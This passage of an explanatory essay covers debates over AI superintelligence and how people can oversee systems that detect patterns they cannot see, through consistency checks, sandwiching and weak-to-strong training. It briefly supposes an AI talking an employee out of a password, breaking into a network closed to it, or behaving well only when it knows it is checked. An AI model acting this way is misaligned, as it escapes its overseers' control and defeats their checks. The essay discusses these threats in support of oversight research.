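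Mathematics also involves more than finding proofs. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians should measure their success by whether they help people understand mathematics. Terence Tao, also quoted in the article, said of the Riemann proof that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did". Tao may prove too harsh, because mathematicians are still working through the argument. But a system could be superhuman at finding proofs without being superhuman at explaining them, which is consistent with Turner's phrase "in many ways".

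### Wang's argument from the Riemann hypothesis

Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote on 22 November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving". On the same day Elon Musk declared that it "has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*. Wang gave reasons, which Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reports in some detail:

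1. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model did extremely well on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The hardest problems in it require far more intellectual ability than most people's daily work.
2. Models still could not do much of that work, because they lacked specialised knowledge, context and practical skills. Two years of progress on these weaknesses made them good at coding, cybersecurity and independent tasks.
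3. The Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever devised, and AI has now helped to prove it.
4. AI research is much less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis.

Wang concludes that models will be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, including their own improvement. He says the remaining obstacle to their greatly surpassing people in every field is "no longer intelligence" but specialised know-how, practical infrastructure and experimentation. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Wang also called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the hypothesis.

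The weak point in Wang's argument is that it ranks problems by how hard they are for people, and the order can be quite different for a computer. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. People find walking easy and chess hard, but engineers found it much easier to build a machine that plays chess than one that walks well. Proving the hardest theorem therefore does not guarantee that a system can do everything people find easier. In Wang's own history, for example, models that excelled at the competition in 2024 still couldn't do much ordinary engineering.

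Wang attributes that failure to a lack of know-how rather than a lack of intelligence, but the line between the two is unclear. If a new employee solved every puzzle but never learned from mistakes on the job, colleagues might well say the employee lacked a kind of intelligence. If intelligence includes the ability to learn from experience, some of the gaps Wang lists are gaps in intelligence.

A better argument for Wang's conclusion rests on how easily results can be checked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which unfortunately includes making better AI. A developer can often measure within days whether a change has improved a model, whereas a new way to prevent heart attacks can take years to test. Wang's forecast is therefore more plausible for AI research than for "nearly every field",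 his phrase as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

Wang runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, so he has a stake in the subject. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* describes his post as part of a "narrative battle" over superintelligence. But the post isn't just advertising, because the proof he praises came from a competitor and he also warns that people could lose control of such systems.

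### Whether a detector is just an instrument

A telescope shows galaxies that the naked eye can't see, and nobody calls it superintelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes similar examples from Bostrom: bats interpret sonar better than people, and calculators are better at arithmetic. If exceeding people at one such task doesn't make a telescope or a calculator superintelligent, then predicting sex from a retinal photograph doesn't make a neural network superintelligent either.

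How people use the word "intelligent" is weak evidence, however, because they tend to stop applying it to a task once a machine can do it. Chess was once considered a pinnacle of human intellect but lost that status after computers mastered it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a remark attributed to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

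The argument is better if it rests on what an instrument does. A calculator carries out a fixed kind of operation, and a person decides which calculation is worth doing and what the answer means. In the 1970s mathematicians used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The computer checked far more cases than people could have, but the mathematicians had worked out why checking those cases would prove the theorem. The retinal network is an instrument in this sense, because people chose the question and the network gives the same kind of answer for every photograph.

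Even a system that chooses what to look for isn't necessarily superintelligent, because choosing can be very simple. A program can find a name in an alphabetical list of a million by looking at the middle name, discarding the half that cannot contain the answer and repeating. It needs at most 20 looks and uses each one to choose the next, but it follows a rule that a child could learn. A bat chooses which insect to chase, and its sonar exceeds anything people can do unaided, but it isn't superintelligent either.

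Unlike a telescope or other instrument, some AI systems can choose among many possible approaches without a fixed rule. GPT-5 did this when it decided which experiments to run, and Claude did it when it suggested how many theta lifts the Riemann proof needed. This ability doesn't make them superintelligent, because they may choose no better than a good scientist and succeed by trying more options.

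Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by letting GPT-5 and a group of biologists each run the same number of experiments, say 100. If GPT-5 found better results, it would be choosing experiments better than the biologists. If it led only when it could run 6,000, its advantage would come from running more experiments.

### Strange intelligence

Smith and Wang both compare AI with people as if intelligence were one quantity. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think that this is a mistake. They argue as follows:

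1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments.
2. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
3. Nobody has a principled way to list them all or to decide how much each should count.

Any single score for overall intelligence therefore depends on arbitrary choices, such as how much weight to give each domain. For this reason, Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to abandon the usual sequence from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. They also object to using people as the standard. People cannot detect electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and a dolphin that judged them for this would be as unfair as a person who judged a chess program for failing to find its way to city hall.

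Intelligence tests can be useful for assessing people because human abilities are often correlated. If the correlation between an IQ test and another ability is 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above average on the test will be, on average, one standard deviation above average in that ability. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but the correlation was measured in people and may not hold for models. We can therefore infer little from the score alone about what else a model can do.

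Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence *familiar* and AI *strange*. A strange intelligence has an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and may combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, even within one domain. They expect these patterns to last, because AI systems are structured differently from brains and learn from different experience.

They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of a *savant system*, which exceeds people in at least one ability and falls well below them in others. Schneider counts chatbots as savant systems, although they are much more general than a chess program. Under what she calls the standard view, human-level AI behaves like a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks. Even if developers fixed all of chatbots' weaknesses, they would have to make them worse at some things to fit that description. People waiting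 for humanlike AI as a sign that superintelligence is near may therefore never see that sign. Her examples include Llama 2, a model from 2023, so some of the weaknesses she mentions, such as trouble with counting, may no longer apply.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a reservation about the name because it comes from "savant syndrome", a term for people who combine a disability with an extraordinary skill. Many autistic people object to the term because others have long stereotyped them as savants.

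Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single scale of intelligence does not rule out superintelligence. A system that outperformed people in every domain would rank above them however the domains were weighted. Bostrom's definition requires a list of the domains that matter and a comparison in each, but not a total score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do think that an AI system with superhuman strengths and some weaknesses is much more likely than one that outperforms people in virtually all intellectual tasks. But this is a prediction about future systems, and it could be wrong even if they are right that intelligence has no single scale.

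### What surprising errors show

Altering an image so slightly that a person would not notice can make a neural network mistake one object for another. Some researchers conclude that the network never learned what the objects are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Goodfellow and colleagues, who compared such systems to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it.

They prefer the explanation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose 2019 experiments found that networks respond consistently to features of the data that people can't see. The altered image looks unchanged to a person but has changed in a way that the network detects. On this account, the errors and the retinal network's success both depend on features that people can't see.

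Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that optical illusions fool people, yet nobody takes this as proof that people are unintelligent. They infer that one bizarre mistake doesn't show that an AI system lacks general intelligence. The same reasoning applies to success, so an excellent result on one kind of task doesn't show that a system is broadly capable. KataGo, for example, plays ordinary games of Go at a superhuman level but fails to recognize rings of stones, and neither fact shows what it could do outside Go.

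This view could become an excuse for any failure if its supporters dismissed each new error as strange. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this by limiting their claim to single tasks or small numbers of tasks. If a system failed at a third of a thousand varied everyday tasks, that would be strong evidence that its general ability is limited. A single error, such as missing a patient's cancer, can also do serious harm, however strange the error is and whatever it shows about intelligence.

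### Learning speed as the measure

Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, also reject the human standard in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that human intelligence seems general only because people can't perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary computers easily beat him, so he is good at chess only compared with other people.

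Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argues that a human brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything a computer can compute. Musk agreed with him. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

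Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. A rule that sorts patients into sick and healthy must give an answer for each combination, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Nobody could learn more than a tiny fraction of them, but nearly all are lists of answers with no pattern, which nobody would want to learn. Hassabis can accept this calculation and still call people general, if "general" refers to problems that matter to them.

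Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialized AI systems will outperform general ones, so different systems should handle tasks as unlike as folding proteins and folding laundry. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. They add that training one system on several tasks can make it worse at each, because the tasks compete for its capacity.

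The theorem covers all possible problems, including patternless ones, so it doesn't show that specialised systems must do better on the problems people care about. AlphaFold supports Goldfeder and colleagues' case, but the Riemann proof counts against it because Claude is a general language model. The researchers allow for general systems with specialised parts, which makes their claim harder to test because they could attribute a general system's success to those parts.

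Their proposed goal is *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which they define as the ability to adapt so as to outperform people at any task they can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills, so even a long list of things a system cannot yet do would not count against it if it could learn them quickly.

Comparing how fast people and AI systems learn is hard. People improved after Delavari and colleagues briefly trained them to tell male from female retinas, whereas the network needed thousands of photographs. But the participants were looking for differences that researchers had already found with the network's help, so their training time alone makes people look faster than they are. A fair comparison would have to specify what each learner knew beforehand and whether speed is measured in hours, examples or cost.

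Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection also applies to this measure. A system may learn languages quickly and physical skills slowly, so someone must still decide how much each task counts towards its overall learning speed. Goldfeder and colleagues count only tasks with "utility", but admit that they have not yet defined that term precisely.

### Power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that talk of superintelligence focuses on the wrong property. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues against the common picture of AI as a separate species, "a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity". They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society and are still normal technologies in their sense. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they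 add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

Their argument depends on distinguishing intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. People hope for or fear the effects of superintelligence, and those effects depend on what a system can reach and control, including money, machines and computer networks, as well as on how well it reasons. People decide much of that access and control when they put a system to use. They should therefore ask how much power a system has, and limit it where necessary, whether or not they call the system superintelligent.

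A system's ability does not determine how much power it has over people's lives. The retinal network is superhuman compared with the people tested so far, but it can only return a prediction. A crude program that decided which patients got an intensive-care bed would have far more power.

Smith also separates the two, although he thinks superintelligence is already here. In the essay that Asia Times reprinted, he says AI could take control of the Earth today if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of its own production, though he admits he may be wrong. These conditions are mostly about power, and he suggests restricting autonomy, robots or automated production if people want to stay in control. In a later essay, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that the debate about AI safety should centre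 on whether AI will rapidly improve itself.

The best reply is that intelligence can be a way to gain power. According to NDTV, Turner considers persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity the most important skills. A system with these skills might talk an employee into giving it a password, or find a flaw that let it into a network its operators had closed to it. How well people could limit the system would then depend partly on how capable it was. On this view, intelligence still matters, but some kinds matter much more than others, and superhuman skill at reading retinas would add almost nothing to a system's power.

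### Which disagreements evidence could settle

One way to test whether a dispute is about words is to stop using the word "superintelligence" and see what disagreement remains. Smith and a critic who follows Bostrom's definition could agree that models read faster than any person, cover more subjects and still have serious gaps, which would leave only the name in dispute. Other disputes would continue without the word, some about facts and some about which abilities people care about most.

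| Question | What the disagreement is about | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can a system with serious gaps be superintelligent? | Words | A stated definition |
| Is practical know-how part of intelligence? | Words | A stated definition |
| Are people general or specialised? | Mostly words | Saying whether "general" covers all possible tasks or only those that matter to people |
| How much should each ability count? | Priorities | A decision about what the system is for |
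| Does skill at proofs carry over to other research? | Facts | Trials on problems chosen in advance, with failures counted |
| Do specialised systems outperform general ones? | Facts | Contests with equal budgets |
| Can a capable system gain power that people did not grant it? | Facts | Tests of systems with restricted access, and records of incidents |
| Will AI far exceed people at judgement? | Facts | Comparisons on decisions whose outcomes become known |

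Wang's forecast depends heavily on whether skill at proofs carries over to other fields. To test this, researchers could choose 100 unsolved problems in mathematics and 100 in each of several other fields, give a model the same budget for each and publish every result. The skill would seem to carry over if the model solved 20 of the mathematical problems and 18 of those in biology, but not if it solved only 1 in biology. The comparison could only be rough, because specialists would have to judge which problems are similarly difficult for people.

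Smith and Wang are both willing to talk of superintelligence, but they disagree about how far AI can surpass people's judgement. Wang expects AI to vastly outperform the best people in nearly every field. Smith thinks people may already be close to the limit of what is possible at some things, such as drawing conclusions from sparse data. If so, AI might become far better than Tao at mathematics but never much better than a thoughtful person at choosing a restaurant.

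Suppose chance prevents anyone from forecasting some kind of event correctly more than 70% of the time, and the best people manage 68%. Even the best possible forecaster would beat them by only two percentage points. Researchers could look for such a limit by scoring successive models on the same kind of forecast. If scores kept rising far above those of the best people, that would count against Smith's suggestion. Levelling off just above them would support it, though less strongly, because the models might only have run out of useful training data.

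## How can people check a system that detects what they cannot?

The usual safeguard for an AI system is a person who reviews each answer and overrides those that seem wrong. This works when the reviewer can recognise a mistake, but it can make the results worse when the system uses a pattern that the reviewer cannot see.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 920 right. A reviewer overrides 100 answers without being able to tell which are wrong, so about 92 of the overrides spoil a right answer and 8 repair a wrong one. The number of right answers falls to

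920 − 92 + 8 = 836

and the number of errors more than doubles, from 80 to 164. In general, if a reviewer overrides k answers and a share q of them were wrong, the number of right answers changes by k(2q − 1). Overrides therefore help only if more than half of them fall on the model's errors.

That condition is hard to meet when errors are rare. Right answers outnumber wrong ones here by 11.5 to 1, so the reviewer must be more than 11.5 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If the model were right 990 times out of 1,000, the figure would be 99. A reviewer can avoid this problem by sending doubtful cases for another test instead of overriding them. Even if the reviewer chose 100 cases at random, a reliable test would correct about 8 errors and introduce none, though most of the tests would only confirm right answers.

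### Decisions that people and AI make together

Real reviewers usually choose better than at random, but often not well enough. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations outperformed people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

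Systems that combined people and AI outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but they did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems.

One research group tested people on several tasks with an AI system that was right 73% of the time. When sorting hotel reviews into real and fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On bird photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. For every 1,000 bird photographs, the AI alone made 270 mistakes and people using it made 100, so they must have corrected at least 170 of its mistakes. For every 1,000 hotel reviews, they introduced 40 more mistakes than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment.

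Someone checking a pattern they cannot see is in the same position as the hotel-review participants, or a worse one. Consistent with this, the cardiologists who read heart tracings with EchoNext's help improved but still did worse than EchoNext alone.

Most of the experiments in the 2024 review used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, meaning systems such as language models that produce text or images. The results were much the same. People and AI working together did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI on its own. Combinations did better where people and AI handled separate parts of a task. This is a reason to divide the work instead of having a person check every answer, but it is only a correlation,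 and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

*AutoAnalysis* is itself work that people can check only in part. AI agents found the papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Even if a sample of that size contained no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%.

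### Why a better reader's help may not help

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) used a controlled experiment to study what goes wrong. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients, and varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some radiologists read the same X-ray under every condition, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could compare one person's judgement of the same patient with and without this information.

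The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the AI never received, reduced their average error by 4%. Seeing the predictions did influence the radiologists, reducing the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. Their accuracy improved when the AI confidently predicted that a disease was absent and fell when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

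According to Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, and they treated it as independent evidence although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 4, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four. A radiologist who notices the shadow should raise the estimate to 50%. If the AI's warning is based on the same shadow, it adds no new evidence. A radiologist who counts it as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80%.

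Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital should send most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist with AI help. A hospital also cannot easily reserve the help for radiologists who would benefit. According to Agarwal and colleagues, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a further analysis of 140 of the participants, found that neither a radiologist's characteristics nor unaided accuracy predicted the effect of AI help.

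Other evidence on imaging is mixed. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a review of studies on three-dimensional breast X-rays, found no significant improvement when radiologists had AI help, though it could have missed a small one. The pancreatic lesion system described earlier did improve radiologists' readings. Radiologists can often see such a lesion once something draws their attention to it.

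The chest X-ray study also shows how hard it is to find a standard for judging the AI. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five experienced specialists. This works for findings that specialists can see, but if the AI had detected a real disease that all five missed, its answer would have counted as an error.

### Whether people lose the skill to check

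A reviewer also has to stay good at the task. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but switched it off on some days, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

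The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI system was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme during the study, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations almost doubled. Doctors may have been busier, and their patients may have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long each examination took. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

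Even if the AI was responsible, three months seems a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the system become less motivated and attentive without it. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of ability, but just as bad for patients examined in the meantime. With the system switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than before it was introduced.

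*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, instead calls the evidence on AI-assisted colonoscopy reassuring. Whether using AI weakens doctors' own skills needs to be tested in a randomised trial, which Budzyń and colleagues also call for. Until then, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI system's mistakes should keep measuring how well those doctors detect adenomas without it.

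### Waiting for the outcome

People who cannot judge a system's individual answers may still be able to measure how often it is right, by recording its predictions and counting how many turn out to be correct. With 1,000 outcomes, the standard error on an accuracy of 92% is about 0.9 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a fall to 89%, but the count does not show which future answers will be wrong.

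People can check a system's predictions against later outcomes only if they learn those outcomes whatever the system predicted. Agarwal and colleagues point out that doctors often use the first diagnosis to decide who gets a follow-up test, which creates what economists call the selective labels problem. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients have a cancer. An AI system flags 570 patients, including 70 of the 100, and the hospital does biopsies only on those 570. The hospital will record 70 cancers and no misses, although the system missed 30. It could test some unflagged patients at random, but 1,000 such tests would find only about three of the missed cancers, too few to estimate the total precisely.

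Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a warning of a heart attack leads to treatment that prevents it, the warning will look like a false alarm. Silent trials avoid this, but they delay any benefit to patients.

### Experiments and proofs

In a laboratory, researchers can choose which predictions to test, including predictions that nothing is there. A biologist can check AlphaFold's accuracy for a family of proteins by picking a few at random and measuring their shapes, even if no one can see the pattern in the sequence. But such measurements are slow, and many questions cannot be studied by experiment. For example, researchers may not give people a disease to find out whether a scan would reveal it.

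Mathematics offers a stronger check, because testing an answer can be far easier than finding it. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, a person might divide it by each prime in turn and succeed only at the twenty-fourth, 89. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the numbers. When the two factors are primes with hundreds of digits each, a computer can multiply them in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

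A formal proof has the same advantage, which is why Lean could confirm the Riemann proof before anyone understood the argument. A claim that a patient has cancer cannot be proved this way, because it depends on facts about the patient's body and not only on definitions and rules.

Even when people can easily confirm each find, as in the Hubble search, they may not be able to tell whether the system missed others.

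### Answers that contradict each other

When no outcome, experiment or proof is available, people can sometimes still detect a system's errors by checking whether its answers contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops this idea into a general method. A tester finds inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even though the answers themselves are unknown. If the system's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a forecaster who gives a team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must, to be consistent, give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

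They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person. It scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and even a strong player often cannot say whether a score is right. But an amateur can see that some pairs of positions must have the same value. Fluri and colleagues used four such rules:

- If a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it.
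- If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- If White and Black swap positions, the player to move has the same chances as before.
- If a player makes the move that the program itself considers best, the score should stay about the same.

| Rule | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
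|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Program's best move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| White and Black swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but still appeared in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move that reduced it to zero. Letting the program examine eight times as many continuations reduced the number of contradictions only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Deliberately looking for positions that provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many as random testing. Stockfish, which works differently, also contradicted itself.

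The method can also be used on the retinal network. If the network answers "man" for one of a person's eyes and "woman" for the other, exactly one answer is wrong. If this happened with 10% of people, at least 5% of all the network's answers would be wrong, and a person could calculate that without knowing anyone's sex. The true error rate could be much higher, because the network might give the same wrong answer for both of a person's eyes.

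Consistency is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A network that answered "man" every time would never contradict itself. A network that always recognised a patient's hospital and gave the same answer for everyone treated there would also be consistent, so consistency checks can miss a shortcut.

Training a system to pass one check may not improve the others. Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts by GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but they were off by more than 20 percentage points for 10.9% of questions. When they told it to consider both versions of the question together, that figure fell to 2.9%. But the share of questions on which rewording changed its forecast by more than 20 points rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Newer models may well be more consistent, which would make their remaining contradictions harder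 to find.

### Practising with experts held in reserve

*Scalable oversight* refers to supervision methods meant to keep working when an AI system becomes better than its supervisors. It is hard to tell whether these methods work when nobody can judge the system's answers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that if a system trained under such a method seems to be misbehaving, its supervisors must decide whether to trust the method or their own impression.

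In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this difficulty, called *sandwiching*. Experimenters choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help. They are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that experts can grade the answers afterwards.

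In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version with a chat model that often made mistakes. Participants answered exam questions outside their knowledge, and had five minutes for questions about a 5,000-word story. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of the experts.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
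|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model outperformed both the model alone and people alone, unlike the average human-AI combination in the reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues. One likely reason is that they could question the model. They asked it to quote the passage that supported an answer, then looked for the quotation in the story. As an informal consistency check, they also asked it about each possible answer separately, clearing the conversation in between, and looked for contradictions.

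The experiment was small and in some ways easy. Only four people's results counted for each task, because the researchers left out one participant in each group who had outperformed the model unaided. Participants learned the right answer after every question, so they could find out which tactics worked, which supervisors of a truly superhuman system could not do. Participants were also overconfident. When a group's pooled answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

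Asking for a quotation works when people miss the evidence because there is too much to read. The participants had no time to read the whole story, but they could recognise the right passage once the model pointed to it. Asking for a quotation would not work for a pattern people cannot perceive. If the retinal network highlighted the optic disc, an ophthalmologist untrained in the task would learn nothing from looking at it.

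### A weak teacher and a strong student

People might also supervise a stronger system by training it with imperfect labels, in the hope that it will learn what they meant and not copy their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in the place of the human supervisor. They first trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

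PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60 and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 75 after training on the supervisor's labels has recovered 15 of the 20 points between them, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

A student can outperform its teacher because it may already have most of the ability from earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. The kind of mistakes the teacher makes also matters. If 40% of the labels are wrong but the errors are random, no simple rule fits the errors, and the correct rule still agrees with the most labels. But if the teacher mislabels every photograph of a certain type, the student can learn that mistake as easily as anything else.

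On standard language tasks, GPT-4 was trained on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. It closed about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct answers. Encouraging GPT-4 to be confident, even where it disagreed with the weaker model, raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how developers teach models to behave, and no method worked well on every task.

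*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors and traces the main limits to the teacher's quality and the training objective. If training goes on too long, the student starts to fit the teacher's mistakes. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Those assumptions may fail for a real system, so disagreement does not generally show that the student is better.

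Burns and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with human supervisors. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could do the tasks well, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to draw out of it. An ability that no person has would not appear in such text. Outside an experiment, the ceiling is unknown, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap a weak supervisor has recovered.

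### From narrow systems to general ones

Most narrow systems in this field do not need a weak teacher, because they have a fixed set of outputs and known correct answers to compare them with, such as those in the patient records used for the retinal network. People can supervise such a system well without seeing the patterns it detects, as long as the test patients resemble the patients it will be used on.

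Open-ended work often has no recorded correct answer to check against, and no single correct answer. For example, if a language model writes two very different research plans, both may be good. An error rate is also harder to interpret for a general system, because its users keep changing the mixture of tasks. A model that is right 92% of the time on one mixture may do far worse on another.

Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of code so complicated that people cannot judge whether it is safe or does what the user wanted. The Riemann proof was longer, yet people could check it because everything in it served one precisely stated theorem. Few users could state what they want from a program so exactly, so the lack of a clear standard to check against is a bigger obstacle than the code's length.

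Some of the methods also work with a general model if people design the work to suit them. People can ask the model for quotations, proofs, testable predictions or programs that must pass a set of tests, and divide a large task into parts that somebody can check. They can also look for contradictions in the answers, as Bowman's participants did. They must still judge whether the model has pursued the right goal, because a plan can pass every test they wrote and still serve the wrong one.

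Another advantage of narrow systems is that they cannot deceive the people checking them. The retinal network cannot distinguish a test photograph from a patient's, so its errors on a random sample are a fair guide to its errors elsewhere. Bowman and colleagues want methods that would still work if a model deliberately misled people. A model that could recognise when somebody was checking might behave well only then, and checking more answers would not reveal the difference. Supervisors would need checks that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, or limits on what it can do that hold however it behaves.

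## How does the word "superintelligence" affect the oversight of present systems?

A law that requires tests of AI systems or limits how people use them has to specify which systems it covers. American politicians now use "superintelligence" both for AI in general, including spam filters, and for a future kind of AI that some of them want to ban.

### How politicians and companies use the word

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) is an executive order President Donald Trump signed on 29 September. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing legal meaning of "artificial intelligence". That meaning,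 from a 2020 act, covers computer systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set. The network that predicts sex from a retinal photograph therefore counts as a Super Intelligence under the order.

Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. The government has used the term inconsistently. India TV News' *Trump officially renames AI as 'Super Intelligence'* reports that a White House economic report from the same year distinguishes superintelligence from existing AI.

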